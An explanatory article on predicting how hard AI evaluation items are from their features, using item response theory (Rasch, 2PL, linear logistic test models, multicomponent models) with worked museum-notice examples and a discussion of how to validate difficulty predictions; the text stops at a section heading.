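# Predicting Which Evaluation Items Are Hard for AI Models from the Items' Structure

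## What does it mean for a test item to be hard?

An AI evaluation is a set of separately scored items, each of which may be a question, a request, or a longer task such as fixing a bug in a program. The share of models that fail an item ranges from nearly all to almost none. Item difficulty modelling means explaining these differences using features of the items, such as the length of a passage or the number of facts an answer must combine. Educational researchers have worked on it for decades because examining boards want to know how hard a question is before students see it (*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, 2026). Their statistical methods, known as item response theory, were applied to AI later. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) credit Lalor and colleagues with bringing them to tests of language software in 2016.

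### The response matrix

Work on difficulty starts from a table of results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls it the response matrix. The matrix has a row for each test-taker and a column for each item, and in the simplest case each cell holds a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The small invented example below has a dash wherever a model never took the item.

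| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 100% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 100% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 67% |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Share correct | 80% | 40% | 67% | 67% | |

The share of models that got an item right is an obvious measure of its difficulty, but it depends on which models took the item. Items 3 and 4 are equally hard by this measure. Only models A, B and C took item 4, and they did exactly as well on item 2, which has a share of just 40%. Item 4 looks easier than item 2 only because D and E didn't take it. Item 3 looks harder than item 1 because the two best models skipped it, although every model that took both items got the same result on each.

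The row averages are misleading in the same way. Models C and D have identical results on every item they share, yet D scores 67% and C scores 50% because C was also tested on item 4.

Real response matrices have missing cells like these. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems that grows over time. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that only 88.8% of the cells are full in its matrix of 72 models by 1,055 problems, because older models took earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. Newer models tend to be stronger, so the plain share of correct answers makes the late problems look easier than they are. On GIM, Meta's benchmark of 820 problems, Patel and colleagues write that no two runs of leading models cover the same items, because requests time out and some models cannot read images.

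How much harm this does depends on which results are missing. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products facing six kinds of attack, with a third of the results missing. One weak product was tested only on easy attacks, and the best product mostly on hard ones. Ranking the products by plain average gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order, where 1 would be perfect, while a model from item response theory recovered the order exactly. However, Kang chose the missing results to distort the ranking and generated the data from the same kind of model that recovered it. GIM has few missing results, and its plain averages correlate at about 0.986 with the ability estimates from a fitted model.

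### Ability and difficulty

The way out is to estimate two things together: how able each model is, and how hard each item is. The simplest model that does so carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P, the chance of success, depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty, which are numbers on the same scale. Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, compare the test-taker to a hurdler, whose ability is the height he or she clears half the time.

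If a model has ability 1.5 and an item has difficulty 0.5, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. For the same model and an item of difficulty 3.5, the gap is −2, exp(2) is about 7.39, and P falls to 1/8.39, or about 0.12. When ability and difficulty are equal, P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering it correctly.

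The formula also shows why the share of models that answer an item correctly is a flawed measure of its difficulty: the share also depends on the models' ability. Models with ability 2.5 will get the item of difficulty 0.5 right 88% of the time, while models with ability −1.5 will get it right 12% of the time, even though its difficulty hasn't changed.

To fit the model, software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed ones and zeros most probable, ignoring empty cells. This requires overlap in the items that different models took. In the invented matrix, items 3 and 4 can be compared because all five models took items 1 and 2. Five models are still far too few. Model A got everything right, so any sufficiently high ability fits its row and the estimate grows without limit. For this reason, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), which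 fits such models to language-model results, held data back for testing only in ways that left no row or column all right or all wrong.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* shows that, if the Rasch model fits, dividing one AI model's odds of success on an item by another's cancels the item's difficulty and leaves exp(difference in ability). Similarly, ability cancels when one model's odds on two items are divided. This makes it possible to compare models that took different items. These results depend on the Rasch model fitting, which is easier to check with AI models than with people. A person remembers a question after seeing it once, but an evaluator can put the same question to a language model a hundred times and observe its chance of success more or less directly.

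The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, drops this assumption and multiplies the gap by a discrimination, a number for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

In the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, a test-taker whose ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 1 has a 0.88 chance of answering correctly if the item's discrimination is 2, and a 0.62 chance if it is 0.5. *Frank Baker's "Basics of Item Response Theory"* (Baker, 2002) describes the Rasch model as the 2PL with every discrimination set to 1.

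*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) shows two language models with the same accuracy, 0.833, but clearly different ability estimates, and attributes the gap to one of them having solved harder items. Harder items alone don't fully explain the gap, because under the Rasch model, two test-takers who get the same number of the same items right always get the same ability estimate, whichever ones they got right. For the estimates to differ, the items must have unequal discriminations or some further parameter, such as an allowance for guessing.

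### Hard for whom?

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap between them, and so each predicted chance, unchanged. The zero is therefore set by convention, and Wilson and De Boeck set it at the average ability of the test-takers. As with temperature in Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so an item of difficulty 2 is not twice as hard as an item of difficulty 1.

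So an item's difficulty can't be interpreted without knowing who took the test. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a more elaborate relative of the 2PL to the responses of 12 language models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Even the hardest items rarely had difficulties above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. The gap is a fair sign that the benchmarks had become too easy for those models. But the 1.0 figure depends on the sample, and would have been different without the four models chosen for being weak.

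A change of population can change the order of items by difficulty, as well as their difficulty values. If one group of models is good at mathematics and poor at programming, and another group is the reverse, different items will be hard for each group, and no single list of difficulties will fit both. People and AI models may well differ in this way.

Researchers also have to choose what counts as a test-taker, which is what each row of the matrix represents. For multi-step agent tasks, the test-taker is usually a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds results back to it. Patel and colleagues count one model at two settings of thinking effort as two test-takers. This is reasonable because the lowest and highest settings are 0.6 to 0.9 units apart within several model families.

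### The parts of an item

Suppose an item consists of a museum's visitor notice, a question about it and four answer options. The notice gives ticket prices and the opening hours for each day, including 10 to 6 on Saturdays and 12 to 5 on Mondays. A line at the bottom adds that the museum shuts for an hour at lunch on Mondays. The question is how many hours longer the museum is open on Saturday than on Monday, and the options are 1, 3, 4 and 8.

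The notice is the input, which is the material the test-taker has to work with. In other tests the input may be an image, a long report or a code repository. The question is the query, which is what the test-taker has to do with the input. Answering this query requires five facts (two opening times, two closing times and the lunch hour) and four subtractions, which give the answer 4.

The options belong to neither. They are answer-side features, along with the reference solution and, for programming tasks, the tests a solution must pass. These features can greatly affect how hard an item is. Anyone who misses the line about lunch will get 3, find it among the options and move on. If that option were 12 instead, the same mistake would produce a number that isn't listed, which might prompt a second look at the notice.

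Some items are hard only in the sense that their reference answer is wrong, so a correct answer earns no credit. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found errors in the reference answers of about 1% of the items it tested. Those items were about 3.7 units harder for language models than the rest, enough to reduce an even chance of being marked correct to roughly one in forty.

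A structural feature is any property that one can code from the item itself, without seeing any answers. Examples include the number of words in the notice, the number of facts the query requires, and the number of options. The share of models that chose 3 and the time the models took are not structural features.

Sorting features into these bins does not fully explain where difficulty comes from, because whether a feature matters can depend on the question. If the question instead asks what a child's ticket costs, the line about lunch in the same notice becomes irrelevant. Items that share an input also raise a statistical problem. The Rasch model assumes that, for a given level of ability, success on one item is independent of success on another, and Stanford AIMS Lab warns that several questions on one passage can break this assumption.

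### Measuring, predicting and explaining

Measuring an item's difficulty means assigning it a number based on many test-takers' answers. Cui and colleagues did this for GSM8K by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of 5,000 language models. This gave each problem a difficulty score but did not explain why some problems were harder than others. Wilson and De Boeck call this kind of statistical model descriptive, and contrast it with explanatory models, which include properties of the items, the test-takers or both.

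Predicting difficulty means estimating an item's difficulty score from the item alone, by any method that works. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* cites Zhou and Tao (2020), who trained the language model BERT to sort programming problems into two difficulty levels, with 67% accuracy. Such a predictor can be useful, but it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what made a given problem hard.

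Explaining difficulty means identifying the features that produce it and how much each one contributes. The same review describes a model for mathematics items from a college entrance examination taken by people. The model used eight coded features, including the number of reasoning steps and the complexity of the calculation, and its accuracy was 0.806. That figure is not comparable with BERT's because the items and the task differ, but it is at least possible to examine which features this model relied on. The standard tool for such work is the linear logistic test model (LLTM), a Rasch model in which each item's difficulty is a weighted sum of its features.

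A feature can predict difficulty without causing it. Long notices tend to contain more facts, so length may go with difficulty even if the extra words themselves add none. Cui and colleagues therefore changed one feature of a question, kept the rest the same as far as they could, and measured difficulty again. They report that such edits can shift difficulty in the direction the proposed explanation implies, which is better evidence of a cause than correlation alone.

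The most immediate use of explaining difficulty is to save trial runs. Measuring a problem's difficulty requires writing it first and then testing models on it, which takes a lot of time and computation. People spent about 11 hours writing and checking each GIM problem, and running one model through the benchmark, with five attempts at each problem, uses about 56 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Patel and colleagues calibrated their items on 53 AI test-takers. A writer who could estimate difficulty from the features of a draft could decide whether a problem was worth finishing before testing any model on it.

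Scores would also become easier to interpret. An accuracy of 70% doesn't show a developer what kinds of questions the model gets wrong. If difficulty is known to rise with the number of facts a question requires, the developer can use the model's ability to predict which questions it will struggle with. For example, the developer might find that the model is more likely to fail than succeed when a question requires more than six facts.

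Researchers can also use the features to look for kinds of items that nobody has written. Stanford AIMS Lab lists gaps in current AI benchmarks mostly by field and language, noting for instance that few tests in languages other than English are based on local schooling or law. With a table of structural features, researchers can search for missing combinations, such as a very long input with a query that requires ten scattered facts. An explanatory model can estimate how hard such an item would be, though the estimate becomes less reliable the more the item differs from those that models have already answered.

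## How does an explanatory item response model predict difficulty from features?

The Rasch model treats each item's difficulty as a separate unknown, so it cannot estimate the difficulty of an item that nobody has answered. The linear logistic test model (LLTM), which Gerhard Fischer proposed in 1973, instead calculates difficulty as a weighted sum of an item's features, using the same weights for every item. Given those weights, the model can predict a new item's difficulty from its features.

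### From features to difficulty

Suppose two features of a query about the museum notice affect its difficulty: how many facts from the notice it requires, and whether the test-taker must infer the answer (coded 1) or can find it stated (coded 0). Here are five queries with their codes, and a column of ones for a constant that applies to every query.

| Query | Constant | Facts | Inferred | Difficulty | Chance of success at ability 0.5 |
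|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the museum open on Saturday? | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.75 |
| When does it open and close on Saturday? | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.62 |
| For how long is it open on Saturday? | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| For how long is it open on Monday? | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| How much longer is it open on Saturday than on Monday? | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 |

The columns headed Constant, Facts and Inferred make up the feature matrix. To get the difficulties, multiply each entry by the weight for its column and add up the row. With invented weights of −1.2 for the constant, 0.6 per fact and 0.9 for inference, the rule is:

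difficulty = −1.2 + 0.6 × facts + 0.9 × inferred

The first query needs one stated fact, so its difficulty is −1.2 + 0.6 = −0.6. The Monday query needs three facts (opening time, closing time and the lunch hour) and an inference, so its difficulty is −1.2 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 1.5. Once these difficulties are calculated, the model is the same as the Rasch model. A test-taker of ability 0.5 is 1.1 units above the first query and has a 0.75 chance of success. The same test-taker is 1 unit below the Monday query and has a 0.27 chance.

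In practice the weights are unknown, and software estimates them by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. For these items, the LLTM has three weights to estimate, whereas the Rasch model would have five difficulties.

De Ayala (2022), in *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*, describes part of Fischer's example, a calculus test of 29 problems. Fischer listed eight rules of differentiation and coded each problem 1 for every rule it required. Differentiating x³(x² + 1)⁵ requires the rules for polynomials, products and compound functions, while (x² − 3)/(5x + 4) requires those for polynomials and quotients. The rule for compound functions had the largest weight, adding 1.75 to a problem's difficulty. The rules for sines and cosines added 0.63 and 0.76, and those for products and exponentials made almost no difference.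 (De Ayala prints the large weights as negative numbers, which makes sense only if they measure easiness, so the signs are reversed here.) The model predicts difficulties of −0.18 and −1.58 for the two problems, which give a student of ability 0 a 54% and 83% chance of solving them, respectively.

Baghaei and Kubinger (2015) report in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* that the difficulties Fischer calculated from the eight rules correlated at 0.87 with those from an ordinary Rasch model. That is a good result for so few weights, though Fischer estimated them from the same 29 problems.

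### Coding the features

Subject experts usually fill in the matrix. An entry can be a yes or no, or a count of how often the item requires some operation. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial for AI researchers, illustrates the choice of features with addition. The sums 111111111 + 333333333 and 316184915 + 269435716 have the same number of digits, but the first is much easier. A model whose only feature was the number of digits would give them the same difficulty, so the tutorial adds carrying and the variety of digits as features.

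Coding features that shouldn't affect difficulty can be useful. Baghaei and Kubinger pass on a distinction between radicals, the features that change the thinking an item requires, and incidentals, such as the names of the people in a word problem. If an incidental has a sizeable weight, something is wrong with the test or with the theory behind the matrix. Features can also describe how an item is presented, such as its position in a test booklet. To study the effect of position, researchers give each combination of item and position its own row in the matrix. One study using this method found a small effect of fatigue in a large mathematics test, and another found no effect of position in a matrices test. The same method would work for prompt formats in AI evaluation.

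A mistake in one item's row of the matrix can affect the predictions for every item, because the items share the weights. Suppose a coder overlooks the line about lunch and gives the Monday query two facts instead of three. Its row then matches that of "For how long is it open on Saturday?", although one query has a difficulty of 1.5 and the other 0.9. The software has to fit a single difficulty to both, which shifts the weight per fact for every other item too. De Ayala cites 1993 work by Frank Baker in which even a few wrong entries had a large effect on the weights. *Identifiability of non linear logistic test models* (2000) gives such errors as a possible reason why the LLTM so often fits badly, and considers models that estimate some entries of the matrix along with the weights.

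### When the data cannot settle the weights

Suppose a test contained only two kinds of item, those with one stated fact and those with three stated facts and an inference, and the second kind was 2.1 units harder. Weights of 0.6 per fact and 0.9 for inference would account for that gap. So would 1.05 per fact and nothing for inference, or nothing per fact and 2.1 for inference, as long as the constant changed to match. All three sets of weights would fit the answers equally well, and more test-takers wouldn't help to choose between them. But for a new item with three stated facts and no inference, they would predict difficulties of 0.6, 1.5 and −0.6 respectively.

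If two features always occur together, their separate weights are not identified, meaning that the data cannot determine them. Writing items that have one feature without the other solves this problem. Here, some items would have several stated facts, and others would have a single fact that requires an inference. If the features nearly always occur together, the software will still estimate the weights, but the uncertainty around each will be large.

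The number of items also limits how many feature weights the model can estimate. Baghaei and Kubinger give the maximum, excluding the constant, as one less than the number of items, so a 12-item test can support 11 weights. This is because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, which leaves only 11 independent differences among 12 difficulties. With 11 weights, the LLTM reproduces the Rasch difficulties exactly but explains nothing, since 11 columns of random numbers would fit equally well. Using nine or ten features for 12 items is not much better, even if the fit looks good.

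Because the zero is arbitrary, the constant of −1.2 in the example also has no meaning until researchers choose where to put it.

### Three ways to estimate them

Abilities get in the way when one only wants the weights, and the main estimation methods differ in how they deal with them.

Conditional maximum likelihood removes abilities from the calculation. For example, the first museum query and the Monday query have difficulties of −0.6 and 1.5. If a test-taker got exactly one of the two right, the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2.1)), or 0.89, that it was the museum query. This probability is the same for strong and weak test-takers because ability cancels. The method extends this comparison to the whole test by grouping people according to how many items they got right. The free R package eRm uses this method, and de Ayala works through examples with it, as do Baghaei and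 Kubinger. The method requires the number of correct answers to hold all the information about ability, which is true in the Rasch model but not in the 2PL with unknown discriminations.

Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution for the abilities, usually a bell curve, and averages over it. This method also works for the 2PL. The assumption may be less safe for AI models than for schoolchildren, since a sample of AI models tends to contain clusters of closely related models from a few developers.

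Bayesian estimation gives every unknown a prior distribution, then uses simulation to find which values are plausible given the answers. It takes more computing and more care than the other two methods, but it can handle models that they can't. One of these is the LLTM with a small, reasonable addition.

### What the features leave out

In the LLTM, two items with the same features must have exactly the same difficulty. *When measurement meets machine learning* (Dunn, Skidmore and Rogers, 2026) describes this as an assumption of zero error in the prediction, which real items rarely meet.

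De Ayala's teaching example is a ten-item nutrition test taken by 1,000 people. Each item is coded on two features, whether it uses technical terms and whether it concerns food safety. Four of the items concern food safety and use no technical terms, so the LLTM gives them the same difficulty. An ordinary Rasch model puts them at 0.31, 0.43, 1.56 and 2.09. A person with a 50% chance of answering the easiest of the four correctly has only about a 14% chance on the hardest. The LLTM's difficulties still share about 72% of the variance in the Rasch difficulties, which is a fair fit overall, but the model has no term for the remaining 28%.

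Janssen, Schepers and Peres (2004), in *Models with item and item group predictors*, gave it one by adding a residual to each item:

difficulty = weighted sum of features + residual

The residuals follow a bell curve around zero, and the software estimates its standard deviation along with the weights. Suppose this is 0.8 for the museum items. The predicted difficulty of the Monday query is still 1.5, but a new item with the same features could plausibly have a difficulty anywhere from −0.1 to 3.1, two standard deviations either way. A test-taker of ability 0.5 would then have a chance of success between 0.07 and 0.65. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting only 0.27, the chance at a difficulty of 1.5, because it shows how uncertain the prediction is.

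The residual also lets us measure how much the features explain. If the weighted sums have a standard deviation of 1.2 across items and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.8, the features explain 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.64), or 69%, of the variance in difficulty.

The LLTM has been fitted without the residual for computational reasons. Furr (2017), in *Bayesian and frequentist cross-validation methods for explanatory item response models*, explains that the residual makes maximum likelihood infeasible. If the model has no residual, the software can average over each test-taker's ability separately, which for 1,000 people means solving 1,000 small problems. Adding the residual makes every answer depend on both the person's unknown ability and the item's unknown residual. Because each person answers many items and many people answer each item, the small problems merge into one enormous one.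 Bayesian simulation and fitting the model in two stages both avoid this problem.

### Features of the test-takers

A researcher can also write a test-taker's ability as a weighted sum of features, such as years of schooling for people, or training compute and thinking effort for AI models. Wilson and De Boeck arrange the possibilities in a grid.

| | No test-taker features | With test-taker features |
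|---|---|---|
| No item features | Rasch model | Latent regression Rasch model |
| With item features | LLTM | Latent regression LLTM |

Their models with test-taker features include a residual for the part of ability that the features don't explain, but their models with item features have no such residual for difficulty. Furr's "doubly explanatory" model includes residuals for both ability and difficulty, and the four models in the grid are special cases of a similar model.

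The choice of model depends on whether the items, the systems, or both are new. According to Lalor and colleagues, ordinary item response theory can predict only for items and systems already in the data, while the LLTM can predict for new items but not new systems. Adding features of the systems would in principle cover both. In the same tutorial, they say an LLTM could be applied to the tutorial's results for dozens of language models on thousands of items, but the researchers instead used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

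"Explanatory" is a strong term for these models, since a feature can predict difficulty without causing it. De Ayala would reserve the term for models whose features come from a theory of how people solve the items.

### When every stage must succeed

The LLTM adds up the difficulties of an item's parts, so making one part easier can always compensate for another part that is hard. This is implausible for some items. To answer the Monday query, a test-taker must find the three facts and then work out the answer from them. A test-taker who misses the lunch hour can't make up for it by subtracting well.

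Susan Embretson's multicomponent models are designed for such items. As Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, set them out, each stage has its own Rasch formula, with its own difficulty and its own ability, and the chance of getting the item right is the product:

P = P(stage 1 succeeds) × P(stage 2 succeeds)

Suppose that finding the facts has difficulty −3 and working out the answer has difficulty 1.5. In the multicomponent model, a test-taker with an ability of 0.5 at both stages succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.27, or 0.26, almost the same as the LLTM's 0.27. If the museum then reprints its notice as a table, finding the facts becomes 2 units easier. The additive LLTM lowers the item's difficulty from 1.5 to −0.5, which raises the chance of success from 0.27 to 0.73. In the multicomponent model, the chance of finding the facts rises from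 0.97 to nearly 1, so the chance of success rises only from 0.26 to 0.27.

So two models can predict the same difficulty for an item but different difficulties if the item is changed. This matters to anyone who wants to use a difficulty model to write easier or harder items. Changing the item and testing it again could help to choose between the models.

The models also differ in their predictions about people. Suppose an item has two stages, both of difficulty 1. One test-taker has ability 1 at both stages, and another has ability 3 at the first and −1 at the second. The multicomponent model gives the first test-taker a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of success and the second 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10. A model that adds the two abilities gives both test-takers the same chance, because each has a total of 2. Embretson and Yang call such additive models compensatory, and think they are the wrong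 choice wherever a later stage depends on the result of an earlier one.

Embretson's general component latent trait model uses a separate LLTM to predict the difficulty of each stage from features. Vocabulary might affect only the difficulty of understanding a paragraph, and the level of inference only the difficulty of deciding on an answer. A feature can therefore have a large effect on some items and hardly any on others, depending on which stage most limits success.

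The drawback is that a wrong answer to the whole item doesn't show which stage failed. Embretson therefore had people solve whole verbal analogies and later do the parts separately. They first stated the rule behind an analogy without seeing any answer options, and then chose an option after being given the correct rule. A study of synonym items separated thinking of a possible synonym from judging whether it was right, and found that success depended far more on the first. One can estimate the stages from whole-item answers alone, but less accurately. In a simulation by Embretson and Yang with 2,000 test-takers and 15 items, the estimated abilities had a correlation of about 0.93 with the true ones when answers to the parts were included, and 0.82 when they were not. These results come from people and simulated test-takers, but language models ought to be convenient subjects for such work,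 since an evaluator can set the parts in a fresh session, where the model has no memory of the whole item.

### Fitting in one step or two

A simpler way to get the weights, which needs no special software, is to fit an ordinary Rasch model and then regress the difficulties it produces on the features. De Ayala says this gives results similar to fitting everything jointly. The weights are usually similar, but the uncertainty around them can be very different.

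Baghaei and Kubinger describe a 2011 study in which Chen, MacDonald and Leu analyzed 2,612 Taiwanese students' answers to fraction problems. All six features had a statistically significant effect on difficulty in the LLTM. When the researchers regressed the Rasch difficulties on the same features, two of them, using illustrations and checking wrong options, were no longer significant. They attributed this difference to the regression having too few items to detect small effects.

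Embretson and Yang take a similar view, and count the smaller standard errors of joint fitting in its favour. Furr's work suggests that these standard errors can be too small. A joint fit without item residuals treats every answer as independent evidence about the weights, so its standard errors shrink as more people take the test. But if items differ in difficulty in ways the features don't capture, thousands of answers to the same few items can't show whether a feature makes items hard in general or those particular items happen to be hard.

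Suppose ten items have some feature, ten don't, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the feature's weight then can't fall below 0.8 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.36, even with a million test-takers. If the model left out the residuals, the reported error would fall towards zero as test-takers were added. Embretson and Yang's own simulation seems to understate its errors in this way. It had just 15 items, and the features correlated at 0.75 with the true difficulties of the first stage, which leaves over 40% of the variance unexplained. Yet the joint fit gave standard errors of about 0.01 for the weights. Those are too small if the weights are meant to hold for new items, and the regression's larger errors are closer to the truth.

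Ordinary regression wrongly treats the estimated difficulties as exact. In de Ayala's nutrition test, the standard errors of the Rasch difficulties range from about 0.07 for items of medium difficulty to nearly 0.10 for the easiest item. These errors are harmless with 1,000 people, but with 50 AI models they would be more than four times as large, and largest for the items that nearly every model passes or fails.

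Furr proposes keeping the two stages but carrying the uncertainty from the first into the second. The first stage estimates a difficulty and a standard error for each item. The second uses meta-analysis, a method for combining medical trials of different sizes, to give less weight to items with uncertain difficulties while still allowing each item a residual. Furr reports better estimates of the feature weights than the plain LLTM gives. This seems a sensible default for AI evaluations, which have few test-takers and many items. A full Bayesian fit with residuals does the same in one step but takes more effort to set up.

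### Letting a language model supply the features

People devised all the features described so far. In *BERT-IRT*, Yancey, Runge and colleagues (2024) let a language model supply most of the features. They work at Duolingo, which runs an English test for university applicants. In one task, test-takers complete a passage in which every other word in the middle is missing its second half. Each damaged word counts as an item. Normally, at least 200 people answer each new item in a pilot before it counts towards anyone's score. Yancey and colleagues wanted to shorten the pilot.

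Their model is a 2PL in which the features determine both how easy an item is and how sharply it discriminates. Each item has 3,855 features. BERT, a language model, turns the passage into a list of 768 numbers and the word in its context into another 3,072. The remaining 15 are more familiar, such as how common the word is in American English and how many letters are missing.

The model has so many features, many of them overlapping, that the answers alone cannot determine the weights. Yancey and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large weights, which selects small ones when several sets fit equally well. In the earlier example, where the data showed only a gap of 2.1 between two kinds of item, such a penalty on the two feature weights would give about 0.84 per fact and 0.42 for inference. This pair has the smallest sum of squares, but the answers contain no evidence for it over any other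 pair that produces the same gap. This does not harm predictions for new items that resemble the old ones, but it means that nobody should read the weights as an explanation of difficulty.

The model also gives each item a residual, which lets its difficulty differ from the value predicted by its features. The penalty on residuals is weaker when the features' typical error is larger. This lets the model combine the features with the answers, relying less on the features as it gets more answers. Suppose the features predict a difficulty of 1.5 for an item, with a typical error of 0.8, and the answers alone suggest 2.5. The combined estimate would be about 1.9 with five answers, about 2.2 with 20, and nearly 2.5 with 200.

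Duolingo also already knew its test-takers' abilities from their scores on the other sections, so the model could take those abilities as given. Yancey and colleagues note that it would otherwise have needed more answers.

Duolingo generated 1,039 new passages with the language model GPT-3, collected about 20 answers per item instead of the usual 200, and replaced roughly a third of its stock of passages. It reported no significant loss in the reliability or validity of the scores. This depended on a large stock of older items, whose answers researchers had already used to estimate how features relate to difficulty in the item response model. When they simulated starting without those items, the model needed about 50 answers per item to match the usual pilot. Even with the older items, it needed about a third of the usual data to predict individual answers better than the old method did.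 Test scores can tolerate rougher estimates because errors on separate items partly cancel.

For passages left out of training, with no pilot answers, the predicted and actual shares of correct answers correlated at 0.88. The correlation was 0.69 using only the 15 hand-made features and 0.84 using only BERT's numbers. But most words in a new passage also appear in the training passages. When the researchers held back whole families of words, so that training on "worked" and "works" could not help with "work", the correlation fell to 0.76. This suggests the model had partly learned how hard particular English words are for learners, which is useful to Duolingo but would not help on a different kind of test.

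## How can one tell whether such a model is right?

A difficulty model's apparent accuracy depends heavily on how it is tested, and the easiest tests give the weakest evidence that it is right. The Duolingo model, for example, predicted less well when the researchers held out whole families of words.

### Fit to the answers

The traditional check compares an LLTM with a Rasch model fitted to the same answers. Each model gives the whole table of right and wrong answers a probability, called its likelihood. The Rasch model always does at least as well, because it has more freedom in setting the difficulties. The likelihood-ratio test shows whether the LLTM does worse than chance alone would explain. It uses this statistic:

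2 × (log-likelihood of the Rasch model − log-likelihood of the LLTM)

If the LLTM is exactly right, the statistic will on average equal how many more parameters the Rasch model has than the LLTM. Fischer's calculus test had 29 problems, so the Rasch model had 28 free difficulties. The LLTM had eight weights, so the statistic would average 20 and would exceed 31.4 only 5% of the time.

Lalor and colleagues give the usual rule that the features aren't good enough if the LLTM fits significantly worse. Hardly any features meet this standard, because the LLTM has no residual and so, with enough test-takers, the test will reject it for an error of any size.

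Suppose the features of Fischer's problems explained 97% of the variance in difficulty, leaving residuals with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,000 test-takers, each difficulty would have a standard error of about 0.07 and the statistic would average about 180, so researchers would reject an excellent model. With 50 test-takers, the statistic would average about 28, and the same model would pass more often than not.

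The correlation between the LLTM's difficulties and the Rasch model's is more useful, because it shows how large the errors are. Fischer's was 0.87, and its square, 0.76, is the share of variance the two sets of difficulties have in common. But eight random features fitted to 29 problems would on average account for 8/28, or 29%, of the variance. The standard correction for this lowers 0.76 to about 0.66. No formula can correct for researchers trying several lists of features and reporting the one that worked best.

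### Predicting unseen items

A stricter test is to set some items aside, estimate the weights from the rest, and see how well they predict the difficulties of the missing items. The usual score is R², the share of variance in difficulty that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average difficulty)

Held-out R² is the same quantity for items that played no part in the fitting. Suppose four such items have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Every prediction is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. The squared distances of the difficulties from their average add up to 5, so R² is 0.8. If every prediction were 1 unit higher, the squared errors would add up to 5 and R² would be 0, no better than guessing the average for every item. Predictions worse than that would make R² negative.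 The correlation would be 0.95 with or without the 1-unit shift, because adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change it.

R² is usually too high when it is calculated on the items used to fit the model, because the weights also fit chance features of those items. Much of the research on reading tests has this problem. In *Text Complexity Versus Task Complexity*, Schneider, Chen and Heneger summarize a 2022 review by Ferrara, Steedle and Frantz of more than 100 studies of reading items. Thirteen of these studies explained at least half the variance in difficulty, but only two of the 13 cross-validated their results by checking them on items left out of the fitting. Schneider and colleagues consider the other 11 figures likely to be inflated. The 13 were also the most successful of many attempts, so some of their results are probably due in part to luck.

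Other studies predict whether a model will answer each item correctly, rather than how difficult the item is. They often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. The AUC is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect predictions.

A high AUC doesn't show that the item features are useful. Suppose that, on the same set of items, one AI model gets 90% right and another gets 30% right. A predictor that gives the first model a 0.9 chance on every item, and the second a 0.3 chance, has an AUC of 0.81 without using any information about the items. A fair test therefore compares the predictor that uses item features with one that uses only the AI models' abilities.

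### Items that share an input

Holding out items at random isn't enough to test the model if several items share an input. Schneider and colleagues studied a US state's reading test with 1,493 items, whose writers typically produced 10 items per passage. If a researcher held out a fifth of such items at random, the training items would include about seven others on the same passage as each held-out item.

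A model can exploit this without learning anything general about difficulty. Suppose 30% of the variance in difficulty lies between passages and the rest between the questions on each passage. A model that recognizes the passage and predicts the average difficulty of that passage's training items would have a held-out R² of about 0.2. On new passages, its R² would be about zero. Simple features can also reveal which passage an item belongs to. If only one passage has 347 words, a flexible method such as a decision tree can identify it by its word count.

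The solution is to hold out whole passages, along with every item that uses them. For coding tasks the unit to hold out is the repository, and for items generated from templates it is the template. The right unit depends on what one wants to predict. Testing on random questions is fair only if one plans to write more questions about the same museum notice, rather than about new notices.

Holding out whole benchmarks is an even stricter test, because benchmarks differ in format, subject and style at the same time. Lalor and colleagues describe a small language model that predicted whether 12 larger ones would succeed on items from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. On items like those in its training data, it predicted success better than the larger models' own confidence in their answers did, with an AUC of 0.61. On items from outside that distribution, it was not significantly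 better. Similarly, anyone who wants to predict the results of future AI models should hold out whole model families, since models in the same family tend to fail on the same items.

### The limit set by noise

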